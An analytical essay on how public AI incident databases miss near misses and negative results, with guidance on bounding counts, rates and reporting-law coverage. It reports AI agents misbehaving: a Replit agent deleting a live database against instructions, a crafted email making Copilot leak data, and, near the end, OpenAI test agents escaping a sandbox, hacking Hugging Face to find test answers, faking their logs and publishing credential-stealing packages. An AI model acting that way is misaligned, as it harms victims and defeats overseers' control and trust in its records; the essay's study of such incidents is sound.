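# Missing near misses and negative results in public records of AI failures, and how to bound the conclusions drawn from them

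## What public records of AI failures contain

A failure record is a public catalogue of events in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system failed, somebody misused it, or a researcher showed how to exploit it. Aviation and computer security have kept similar catalogues for decades, and the founders of the AI catalogues shared their aim of helping developers look up past failures and avoid repeating them. Researchers, journalists and policy advisers now also count the entries and conclude from the counts that AI harm is growing or that one kind of system is more dangerous than another.

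Public records of AI failures draw mostly on news stories and on what companies and researchers choose to disclose, so they rarely include failures that somebody caught in time. Many conclusions about AI safety need those cases too. For example, judging whether human oversight works depends partly on knowing how often a person stepped in and no harm followed, and a list of accidents contains little information about that.

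### How an event enters each record

Contributors submit documents about failures, usually news articles, to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and an editor decides whether each one describes a new event or one already in the database. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to open a new entry only for a specific event in which an identifiable AI system helped to cause harm or credible near harm. The harm must go beyond ordinary inconvenience, and at least one source must support the essentials. To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They do not rule on whether an allegation is true.

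A small number of people make most of the submissions to the AI Incident Database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, and that most contributors send in articles they happen to come across. Years may pass before one of them finds an event. In September 2026 the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed among its newest entries the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used a licence-plate reader to monitor his estranged wife. A local television station had reported his arrest in October 2022.

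The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which uses software to sort news coverage. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. A small language model discards clusters that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article in a cluster separately, and the cluster gets the most common label. New articles can join an entry for four days, and later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. The OECD gives the yield as around 10 incidents or hazards a day in one passage and 30 in another.

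AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a hand-curated repository of public controversies as well as incidents. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared entries with "agent" in the title, 20 from AIAAIC and 16 from AIID, and found only six events in both. The sample is tiny, but the small overlap is a reason for concern about relying on a single source.

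The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) is newer and narrower. It covers AI agents, systems that act through tools and delegated authority instead of only producing text. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source, including existing incident databases, security advisories, vendor disclosures, academic demonstrations and court records. They gathered 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record needs a retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event or vulnerability. The curators set aside another 52 leads that lacked this support. They disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that they say bears on what they collected and how they coded it.

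| Record | Size | Date | Who gives the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | 1,460 incidents | Spring 2026 | Mengesha and colleagues |
| AIID | 1,505 incidents | 17 June 2026 | Wang and colleagues |
| OECD AIM | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | Spring 2026 | Mengesha and colleagues |
| AIAAIC | 2,249 incidents and controversies | 17 June 2026 | Wang and colleagues |
| AIR | 487 records | 5 September 2026 | Kumar and colleagues |

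These sizes are not comparable. By September 2026 the newest AIID entry was numbered 1697, but this is not a count of entries, because editors retire identifiers when they merge duplicates. AIM is the largest partly because one event can have several entries. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and stories that combined many cases, three individual cases remained.

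A fifth resource, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to classify AIID's reports by severity and type of harm. It adds no new events, so agreement between the tracker and AIID is not evidence about coverage.

### Near misses and other harmless outcomes

A *near miss* is a failure that could have caused harm but did not. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Uber's autonomous cars running red lights, which is Incident 8 in AIID. A near miss is also a *human rescue* if a person notices the failure and stops or reverses it before any harm, as when a worker sees a robot moving dangerously and cuts the power.

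A *negative result* is a test, run, deployment or study in which the feared failure or effect could have appeared but did not. For example, a security team might hide malicious instructions in 200 emails and find that the email assistant under test obeys none of them. A *blocked deployment* is a system that someone refused, withdrew or shelved before the use in which it might have failed. A hospital blocks a deployment if it tries out a triage model, finds that the model misses sepsis and decides not to buy it.

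Public records of AI failures formally cover near misses. AIID defines an incident as an alleged harm "or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also includes near misses in its working definition of an incident. The OECD reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls events that could plausibly lead to harm "hazards". If a worker cuts a robot's power before it injures anyone, the event is an incident by AIID's definition and a hazard by the OECD's.

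Atherton and McGregor define AIID's near harm narrowly, requiring that something outside the system prevented the outcome. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not qualify, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. A lawyer's private draft with invented citations normally does not qualify either if somebody catches them before filing. This second exclusion matters for studying oversight, because catching a machine's mistake in a draft is probably the most common way people prevent harm from AI errors. The guide lets editors override both exclusions, but AIID probably contains few such cases.

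Negative results and blocked deployments have no natural place in these records. AIID requires an event with harm or near harm, and AIR requires a quotation that establishes an event or a demonstrated vulnerability. The 200 harmless emails meet neither requirement.

AIM's count of 5,312 hazards is not a count of near misses, because the OECD's definition of a hazard includes a "circumstance" in which nothing need have gone wrong. A warning about what a new model might enable can qualify. The classifier has no separate label for near misses, so a near miss and a warning receive the same one. Mengesha and colleagues found that the filters also let through stories that explain a general pattern, accounts of potential vulnerabilities, and composites of many cases. The label also depends on the coverage. The OECD gives the example of an event first classed as an incident that becomes a hazard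 because two of its three articles described a hazard. The number of near misses among the hazards could therefore be far below 5,312. The figure is also not an upper limit on near misses in the world, most of which may never have reached a newspaper.

### How the Agent Incident Registry codes its records

AIR's coding scheme separates how an event became public, which Kumar and colleagues call the disclosure class, from whether it harmed anyone. Other catalogues tend to combine the two.

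| Disclosure class | How the event became public | Records |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild | Someone observed a real attack or attempted attack | 110 |
| Safety failure | The system failed without any adversary to trigger it | 92 |
| Responsible disclosure | Someone reported a vulnerability or a concrete threat in a vendor's product | 199 |
| Research demonstration | Researchers produced the failure themselves | 86 |

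The outcome is a separate field. *Realized harm* means that a real party suffered a consequence. *Demonstrated* covers everything else, meaning failures that someone has shown to be possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything, which counts as realized harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on it. Kumar and colleagues code this event as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer, although the paper describing it had "real-world" in its title.

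Class and outcome are usually correlated, but neither determines the other. One research demonstration counts as realized because it ran attacker-controlled code on the machines of 16 users who had not consented. A safety failure can also be a near miss, but this is rare in AIR, where 87 of the 92 safety failures ended in realized harm.

Two other fields matter for comparisons. Causal role records whether the agent acted (380 records), the AI system was the target (69), a person acted on its output (36), or the source only elicited a response from it (2). Autonomy ranges from assistant through approval-gated copilot, where a person must confirm a consequential step, to semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. Coders judge autonomy by the authority the system exercised in the event, not by the product's marketing. Most of the paper's analysis covers the "primary population", the 336 records in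 which the agent acted and the system was generative, meaning that it produces text, code or other content. This population includes the Replit agent but excludes robotaxis.

One curator assigned or settled the initial labels. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so nobody has measured how often two independent coders would agree. The dataset flags 113 records whose causal role is open to argument.

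### Blank fields and absent records

Data can be missing from public records of AI failures because nobody could fill in a field in an entry, or because an event has no entry at all.

Annotators from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, coded about a hundred incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID), recording whether harm had occurred or nearly occurred. The database's *CSETv0* page lists 41 incidents with harm, 15 near misses and 44 where the answer was unclear. Because the number of missing answers is known, the number of near misses must be between 15, if every unclear case involved harm, and 59, if every one was a near miss, provided the other labels are right.

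The gap is worse in AIR, where the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't describe how safeguards performed. Kumar and colleagues rightly treat safeguard performance in these records as unknown rather than assume that no safeguard existed, and they leave the field out of their quantitative analysis.

That arithmetic is impossible for absent records, because there is no list of unrecorded events, and cleaning the catalogue more carefully will not produce one. Kumar and colleagues point out that they cannot infer the number of undisclosed events from the duplicates they merged, because their sources overlap and are not a random sample. A researcher needs something from outside the record, such as an independent source, a survey, or an assumption about how likely each kind of event is to be recorded.

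Researchers also create gaps when their searches miss records that do exist. Wang and colleagues searched AIID and AIAAIC for agent failures, then checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over. They found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 in all. Near misses that no one recorded are harder to estimate because there are no records to sample.

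### Counts, rates and exposure

Even a complete list of harms would give only a count, not a rate. The rate is the count divided by *exposure*, the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, such as uses, runs or miles driven. The count can rise while the rate falls, or the reverse.

Mengesha and colleagues, for example, studied how often chatbots encourage thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage them, when US users seek support for such thoughts. AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but only half of the 12 were individual cases. The others reported safety tests or covered many cases at once. From published usage figures, the researchers estimated that the number of conversations with a harmful response rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Exposure, the number of conversations in which users sought this kind of support, rose from about 4 million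 to 12 million. The share of these conversations with a harmful response therefore fell from 60% to 33%, even though their number rose.

These estimates are rough. They extrapolate from OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot on the market, and the paper's simulation gives a weight of only 58.6% to the combination of rising use and falling harm per use. But even a rough estimate of use changes the conclusion one would draw from the sixfold rise in entries alone.

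None of the catalogues includes such a denominator. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against presenting AIID's counts as comparative safety rates without one, and Kumar and colleagues rule out using AIR to calculate failure rates or rank vendors. The numerator also needs care because AIR gives a malware campaign a single record regardless of how many victims it had, so twenty records may represent twenty people or many thousands.

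## State the conclusion as a quantity that missing cases could change

Whether missing cases matter to a conclusion depends on what number the conclusion is about. This number is the *target quantity*, and it needs a unit, a population and a period. For example, the claim "agents usually cause harm when they fail" doesn't specify which agents it covers, what counts as a failure or over what period, so nobody can tell which unrecorded cases would count against it. A reader could easily draw this conclusion from the Agent Incident Registry, where 87 of the 92 safety failures ended in realized harm.

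### Turn the sentence into a question

Mengesha and colleagues use a template called SORT, which stands for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. The subject is who or what is at risk, and the opportunity is whatever exposes them to the harm. The risk event is the harm to count, and the timeframe is the period to count it over. The template draws on PICO, a format doctors use to make clinical questions precise.

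In this form, the claim about agents might become the question "Among generative AI agents in live use that fail with no attacker involved, how many failures harm a real party per calendar year?" The answer is a count, but "usually" describes a proportion, so the claim is true only if harmful failures make up more than 50% of all such failures, harmful or not. That total includes every time an agent deleted the wrong folder and the user restored it from a backup a minute later. Few of these events reach a public record.

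The same registry can support the claim that AI failures "usually" cause harm or that they "seldom" do, depending on what counts as a failure. The figure of 87 harmful cases out of 92, or 95%, includes robotaxis and other physical machines. If we keep only generative systems in which the agent itself acted, Kumar and colleagues have 34 harmful cases out of 38, or 89%. If "failure" also covers attacks and vulnerabilities that researchers demonstrated, the figure is 81 out of 336, or 24%. Even 30 unrecorded harmless failures anywhere in the world would lower the 89% to 50%, if no harmful ones were missing.

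A question can also be too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of teenagers who die by suicide with a chatbot's assistance. A search would find few full matches and many partial ones, such as suicides by adults or attempted suicides, which suggests that the question needs widening. Other questions are clear but have no available answer. The researchers also asked how many of the people US police arrest each year on a facial recognition lead are wrongfully arrested because of a facial recognition error. They found no count of such arrests, so they used the share of jurisdictions with the technology as a rough substitute and left the trend unclassified.

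### Which conclusions survive missing cases

| Type of conclusion | Example | What unrecorded cases can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | An agent has deleted a live database | Nothing |
| Minimum count | At least 34 agent failures harmed someone | Nothing, though the true number may be far higher |
| Share | Most agent failures cause harm | Move it up or down |
| Comparison | Autonomous agents do more harm per use than supervised ones | Reverse it, if one kind reaches the record more often |
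| Trend | Harm per use is rising | Reverse it, if recording has changed |
| Cause | Database access makes agents fail | Reverse it, because the uneventful runs are missing |
| Absence | No agent has ever leaked patient records | Refute it with a single case |

Missing cases can't overturn an existence claim or a minimum count if the records are true and no event is counted twice. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes a similar view of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), to which pilots and other aviation staff voluntarily report incidents. It considers the reports very effective for identifying hazards but says they generally shouldn't be used to determine distributions or trends. It also warns that most of the reports are not verified, so even an existence claim may need a second source.

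Duplicates are a bigger problem for minimum counts. Mengesha and colleagues call recorded harm a "hard lower bound" on the true total. Elsewhere they argue that a database that overcounts some incidents is still likely to give a reasonable lower bound, because so much harm goes unreported. The second claim is weaker because it requires missing cases to outnumber duplicates. That is probably true for most harms, but no one can prove it from the database alone.

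A minimum count also depends on how many victims each entry represents. When Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for wrongful arrests in 2024, it found six matching entries and estimated between 15 and 71 arrests. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases for that year. "At least two" holds if those two cases are sound, while "at least 15" depends on how the model read the entries.

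Shares are less reliable because harmful and harmless events may have very different chances of being recorded. For example, Mengesha and colleagues looked at financial firms in two editions of Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Among firms with at least 1,000 employees, confirmed breaches, meaning incidents in which data reached an unauthorized party, made up about 87% of recorded security incidents in the first edition and 96% in the second. Across financial firms of all sizes, the shares were 28% and 34%.

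It would be odd if the largest firms were so much worse at stopping an attack before data leaked. Mengesha and colleagues think it more likely that large firms handle harmless incidents internally and that Verizon's sources get involved mainly after a breach. The 89% for AI agents may have a similar explanation.

### When the record contains no case

People often take "no such case is known" to mean that the event is rare. How rare they can conclude it is depends on the number of uses and on the *recording probability*, the chance that an event of this kind would have entered the record.

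The rule of three is a statistical shortcut for cases where every event would be seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication. If *n* patients have had the operation without the complication, and *n* is more than 30, the 95% upper limit on the probability of the complication is about 3/*n*.

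The rule extends to incomplete records. Suppose the event happens in a proportion *p* of uses and each occurrence is recorded with probability *q*. Each use then produces a recorded event with probability *pq*, so the chance that *n* independent uses produce no record is (1 − *pq*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*npq*) when *pq* is small. The upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%. Setting e^(−*npq*) equal to 0.05 gives *npq* = −ln(0.05) ≈ 2.996, which the rule rounds to 3, so the limit is about 3/(*nq*).

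With a million uses and a recording probability of 1%, the limit is 3/(1,000,000 × 0.01), or 3 events per 10,000 uses. At that rate, the million uses would produce 300 events, of which three would be recorded on average. There would still be a 5% chance that none were recorded.

| Recording probability | Upper limit per million uses, with no recorded event in a million |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 20% | 15 |
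| 4.8% | 63 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |

Two of these probabilities have some basis in other fields. Mengesha and colleagues cite US research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, suggesting that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or Better Business Bureau. According to the FAA's *Business Rules* for its copy of the ASRS database, less than 20% of submitted reports enter the database. Many incidents are never reported at all. An AI mistake that a user quietly corrects may well have a lower chance of reaching a public record than either figure.

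If the recording probability is zero, the formula gives no limit. ASRS forwards reports of aviation accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board instead of processing them, so a search of its database for accidents should find none, however many aircraft crash. The probability that public records of AI failures include a near miss is close to zero, so someone who finds no near misses of a certain kind learns very little about how often they happen.

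The formula also assumes that the uses are independent and carry the same risk, so a million uses of a chatbot for recipes don't put an upper bound on the risk of using it for drug doses. The recording probability is nearly always uncertain, and the cautious choice is the lowest defensible value.

The upper limit is also not an estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) warns that using 95% limits to be conservative may backfire when the limits are used in further predictions or decisions. For example, a safety team that ranks hazards by their upper limits will put the least studied hazard first, even if everyone has good reason to think it harmless. Under the paper's approach, the team would instead state what it believes about the rate, using all the information it has, and calculate from that.

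### Why failures alone cannot show what causes failure

Suppose a record holds 100 agent failures, and in 90 of them the agent could write to a live database. Concluding that database access causes failures would also require data on the runs that didn't fail, which the record leaves out. The table assumes that the 100 failures came from 100,000 runs and varies only how many of those runs had access.

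| Runs with access | Failures per 1,000 runs with access | Failures per 1,000 runs without access |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 3.0 | 0.14 |
| 90,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 99,000 | 0.9 | 10.0 |

The same 100 failures could occur whether agents with database access fail 21 times as often as agents without it, equally often, or much less often. Collecting more failures doesn't help if the successful runs are still missing. Even with records of all 100,000 runs, the comparison would only show an association, because companies might give database access to the agents that do the hardest work.

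Investigators can still establish what caused a single failure, since logs and interviews may show that one missed step led to the next. But this doesn't establish how often missing the same step leads to failure elsewhere.

### The Knight Capital example

On 1 August 2012, an error in the automated trading system of Knight Capital, a US broker, cost the firm hundreds of millions of dollars in 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old trading function, and that function was still on the eighth server. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that stopped this function once an order was complete, so the server kept trading. While processing 212 customer orders, it made about 4 million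 trades.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) uses the Knight disaster to illustrate a formula in which expected loss equals the probability of a failure, times the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, times the average severity of the harm. Separating the two probabilities is useful because testing lowers the first and human oversight lowers the second. For Knight, the paper uses a loss of $440 million, a 0.9 probability that failure leads to harm, and a maximum exposure of $500 million as the severity. Solving for the probability of failure gives about 0.98 "per deployment event".

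This number is not a failure probability. Expected loss is an average over all deployments, including those where nothing went wrong, whereas $440 million is what Knight lost in one deployment, selected as an example because it was a disaster. Any disaster with a loss close to the maximum exposure would give a similar number, however rare it was.

The formula turns the size of the loss into a probability, so some inputs give a result greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability. The SEC puts the loss at more than $460 million, which gives 1.02. Srivastava and Sah's credit-scoring example uses 0.85 for the probability of harm at the same level of automation, and with that value their $440 million gives 1.04. The SEC also describes an earlier error, in October 2011, when Knight left test data in use after a drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. With the same 0.9 and $500 million, that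 event would give a failure probability of 0.017.

A SORT question would be how many of Knight's software deployments in a year led to erroneous orders. The SEC order doesn't count the uneventful deployments, so it isn't enough to answer this question. It does report that seven of the eight servers processed the new orders correctly. If, for illustration, one deployment in 200 went wrong, the failure probability would be 0.5%.

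Srivastava and Sah estimate that stronger oversight would have cut the expected loss by 83%, assuming that it lowered the probability of harm from 0.9 to 0.15. The failure probability cancels out of this percentage but still affects the saving in dollars, which is about $370 million per deployment with their failure probability of 0.98 and under $2 million with 0.005. That difference could easily change how much oversight is worth buying.

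The paper presents Knight as an illustration, leaves validation to future work, and lists the number of deployments among the data that validation would need. It also warns that incident databases over-represent highly visible events. Yet its conclusion cites the "near-certain failure probability" as a reason to move spending towards deployment controls.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. If someone had read one and fixed the eighth server in time, the mistake would have been a near miss caught by a person, and probably few people outside the firm would have heard of it.

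## Find where harmless outcomes drop out of the record

A failure must pass through several stages before it enters a public record, and a harmless failure is more likely to drop out at almost every stage. Mengesha and colleagues describe the stages as a funnel with six filters. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as a failure of AI, and create a lasting record of it. That record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

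The funnel describes harmful events, but the same filters apply to near misses. Suppose two hospitals use the same AI tool to suggest drug doses. At the first, the tool suggests ten times the right dose of a blood thinner, a nurse gives it, and the patient has a serious bleed. At the second, the tool makes the same mistake, but the nurse notices and enters the correct dose.

### The six filters

A serious bleed makes staff look for a cause. The nurse at the second hospital also noticed the error, so her near miss passes the first filter, but many others would not. If a patient received too much of the drug but tolerated it, perhaps nobody would find out.

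Many failures set off no alarm, even among those that later became public. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) examined 36 failures documented in sources such as court papers, regulatory filings and companies' own post-mortems. She classed 53% as silent, meaning people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks or months later. The sample is small, and one independent researcher assembled it. We can't use it to estimate how common silent failures are among all failures, because it leaves out silent failures that nobody discovered and obvious ones that engineers fixed within minutes and never wrote up.

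One of Bajaj's other examples is a bug in TRL, an open-source library for training language models. The bug made some training runs use the wrong calculation while the usual measures of progress looked normal. It was discovered only because a contributor compared the code with another model's published specification.

The second filter is attribution. At the first hospital, investigators might trace the overdose to the AI tool or blame the nurse. At the second, an investigation is unlikely, and the nurse may assume that a colleague mistyped the patient's weight. Even people who lose money to a fraud often can't tell whether AI was involved. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, and only about 4,400, or 6%, mentioned AI. But around 85% of the complaints concerned a kind of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media, so Mengesha and colleagues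 think the true share is probably well above 6%.

Harm also creates paperwork, such as medical notes, an insurance claim and perhaps a lawsuit, but the nurse's correction at the second hospital may overwrite the wrong dose. A similar imbalance may help explain why breaches dominate the recorded incidents at large financial firms. Disclosure rules give these firms a strong reason to investigate whether an attacker took any data.

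Disclosure is probably the stage that most reduces near misses' share of the record. An injured patient has a reason to complain, and may have a lawyer or a relative who calls a newspaper. The patient at the second hospital doesn't know anything went wrong. The staff do know, but speaking publicly could worry patients, invite legal trouble or breach a confidentiality clause in the supplier's contract. The first hospital has the same reasons to keep quiet, but an injury is much harder to keep private.

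Companies often stay quiet even about failures that are already public. In 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) began tagging official responses from the organisations that had built or used the system involved. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, report that only 5.8% of new incidents since then had one. The true figure may be higher, because contributors to the database may have missed some responses. Still, companies that rarely discuss published failures are unlikely to volunteer unpublished ones often.

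Whether an event enters the database depends heavily on how newsworthy it is. Suppose each article about an event has an independent 10% chance of reaching the database. An event with one article then has a 10% chance of getting in, while an event with 20 articles has a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Coverage does vary this widely. Richards and colleagues found between 1 and 58 reports per incident in AIID. A dosing error that was corrected in time would probably get no articles.

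Language and region affect several filters at once. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to sue, no journalist covers the story, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem. The harm goes unrecorded, and a near miss in the same country would be even less likely to enter the record.

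The last filter is scope. Given AIID's narrow definition of near harm, its editors could reasonably treat the corrected dose either way.

### How modest losses multiply

The *selection ratio* is how many times more likely a harmful event is than a harmless one to enter the record. The table uses invented probabilities to show how this ratio might arise for the dosing tool. Each probability is the chance that an event passes a filter after passing all the filters above it.

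| Filter | Overdose that injures a patient | Near miss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Attribution | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| Recording | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Disclosure | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Capture | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| Scope | 100% | 50% | 2 |
| All six | 16.2% | 0.11% | 144 |

Each filter passes injuries at most five times as often as near misses, but together they make an injury 144 times as likely as a near miss to enter the record. If the tool caused 100 injuries and 10,000 near misses, the record would hold about 16 injuries and 11 near misses. A reader would conclude that 59% of the tool's dosing errors injured a patient, when the true figure is 1%.

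The selection ratio is very sensitive to the inputs. Halving the near-miss probability at every filter would raise it from 144 to about 9,200, so neither number is a reliable estimate for a real database.

Fixing one filter may not help much. If staff detected every near miss, the chance of an entry would rise only from 0.11% to 0.19%. If hospitals disclosed near misses as readily as injuries, the selection ratio would still be about 29.

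Mengesha and colleagues write that reporting biases "compound multiplicatively". This is exact if each probability applies only to events that passed the earlier filters, as in the table. Multiplying separate averages can give the wrong result, because an event that passes one filter is often more likely to pass the next. Suppose half of all events happen in English-speaking countries and have an 80% chance of passing each of two filters, while the rest have a 20% chance at each. The average is 50% at each filter, so multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance of passing both. In fact, 64% of the first group and 4% of the second pass both, which is 34% of all events.

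### Why people seldom report failed attacks

Attackers have no reason to announce failed attempts, and their targets may never notice them. For example, a spam filter may delete an AI-written phishing email before anybody reads it. Someone who does read the email and recognises the fraud will probably delete it without knowing whether AI wrote it.

The missing attempts make it hard to say whether AI misuse is becoming more or less dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out whether AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms were causing more harm per attack, but concluded that there wasn't enough public evidence to tell. They would have needed the total number of attacks, including unsuccessful and undetected ones.

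AI companies can see some failed attempts because attackers use their models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish reports about people they have caught misusing their systems. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches drew on Anthropic's data about 793 "threat actors" who had broken the company's rules between March 2025 and February 2026. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the median actor had sought help with about 15 attack techniques, and the most extreme with 40 to 50. Few of these people would appear in a record built from news stories.

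However, 793 is a count of offenders, so it doesn't show how many attacks they launched, how many succeeded or how many people they harmed. It also excludes attackers who escaped Anthropic's detection, used another company's model or ran an open model on their own computers. Companies also choose which cases to publish, so their threat reports may over-represent attacks that their own defences stopped. News stories over-represent attacks that worked, but combining them with threat reports wouldn't necessarily give a balanced sample.

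### What the law requires companies to report

Legal duties to report could help with the disclosure filter, but most begin only after serious harm has occurred. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also found no consensus, as of July 2025, on what counts as an AI "incident".

The EU AI Act has two main reporting duties. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. Article 73 covers providers of "high-risk" AI systems. Both depend on the term "serious incident", which the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* examines in detail. The incident must directly or indirectly lead to one of the following:

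- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A near miss would usually lead to none of these. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying its own parameters out of a secure environment. Such a breach might hurt nobody, so this reading would cover some near misses. But the guidelines don't bind companies or courts, and the Institute for Law & AI considers it unclear whether near misses count more generally. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says a report on a general-purpose model should include data on near misses, but only where they seem connected to a serious incident. A near miss with no such connection may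 therefore never be reported to the regulator.

Article 73 will take longer to have much effect. In September 2025, when the European Commission released the draft guidance described in Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), companies expected the rules for high-risk systems to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed those rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Providers are unlikely to file reports under Article 73 until their systems legally count as high-risk.

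California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The Institute for Law & AI describes four categories of incident. Two of them, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model, are reportable only if they cause death or bodily injury. A third requires harm on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

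The fourth category could include a near miss, because it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt. However, the deception must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer has to judge for itself whether it does.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Gluck (2025), in *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, compared the bill with California's law before New York's governor had signed it. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reported that the unsigned version required companies to report hacking even when there was only a potential for serious harm. Mengesha and colleagues, writing after the governor had signed the bill, describe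 both states' laws as capturing only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events. The earlier bill is therefore weak evidence that the final law covers near misses.

| Law | Does it cover near misses? | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Some security breaches, on the Commission's reading; otherwise unclear | No required publication of reports |
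| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Generally not, on the wording of "serious incident" | No required publication of reports |
| California SB 53 | Some cases of deception by a model | An annual aggregate |
| New York RAISE Act | Uncertain | No required publication of reports |

A duty to report near misses to a regulator wouldn't add them to a public record if the reports stayed confidential. California's SB 53, for example, exempts the reports from the state's public-records law, according to the Legislature's summary of the bill.

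Rules for a single industry can make the imbalance worse. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars, including collisions with pedestrians and those that set off an airbag. This produces an unusually good record of crashes, with 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. But if a car stops just short of a pedestrian, there is no crash to report. When only the reporting of harm improves, the selection ratio rises.

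### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes what happened. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. It also confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The models exploited an unknown flaw in a service that downloaded software packages, moved between machines until they reached the internet, and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said the models were looking for the answers to the test.

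Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. The intrusion was detected partly because it had a victim with a competent security team. The record of what happened was unreliable in places because the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

California did not require a report of the hack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Nobody had been physically injured. KQED and Mission Local also report that the law excludes events during safety evaluations. The Institute for Law & AI doesn't mention this exclusion, but three of the law's four incident categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage, so the hack would not have qualified under those anyway.

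GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) notes that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. It isn't clear that the law required this. The Institute for Law & AI points out that "property" in the EU definition seems to mean physical objects, so only the Commission's wider reading clearly favours a duty to report. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident to the EU's AI Office.

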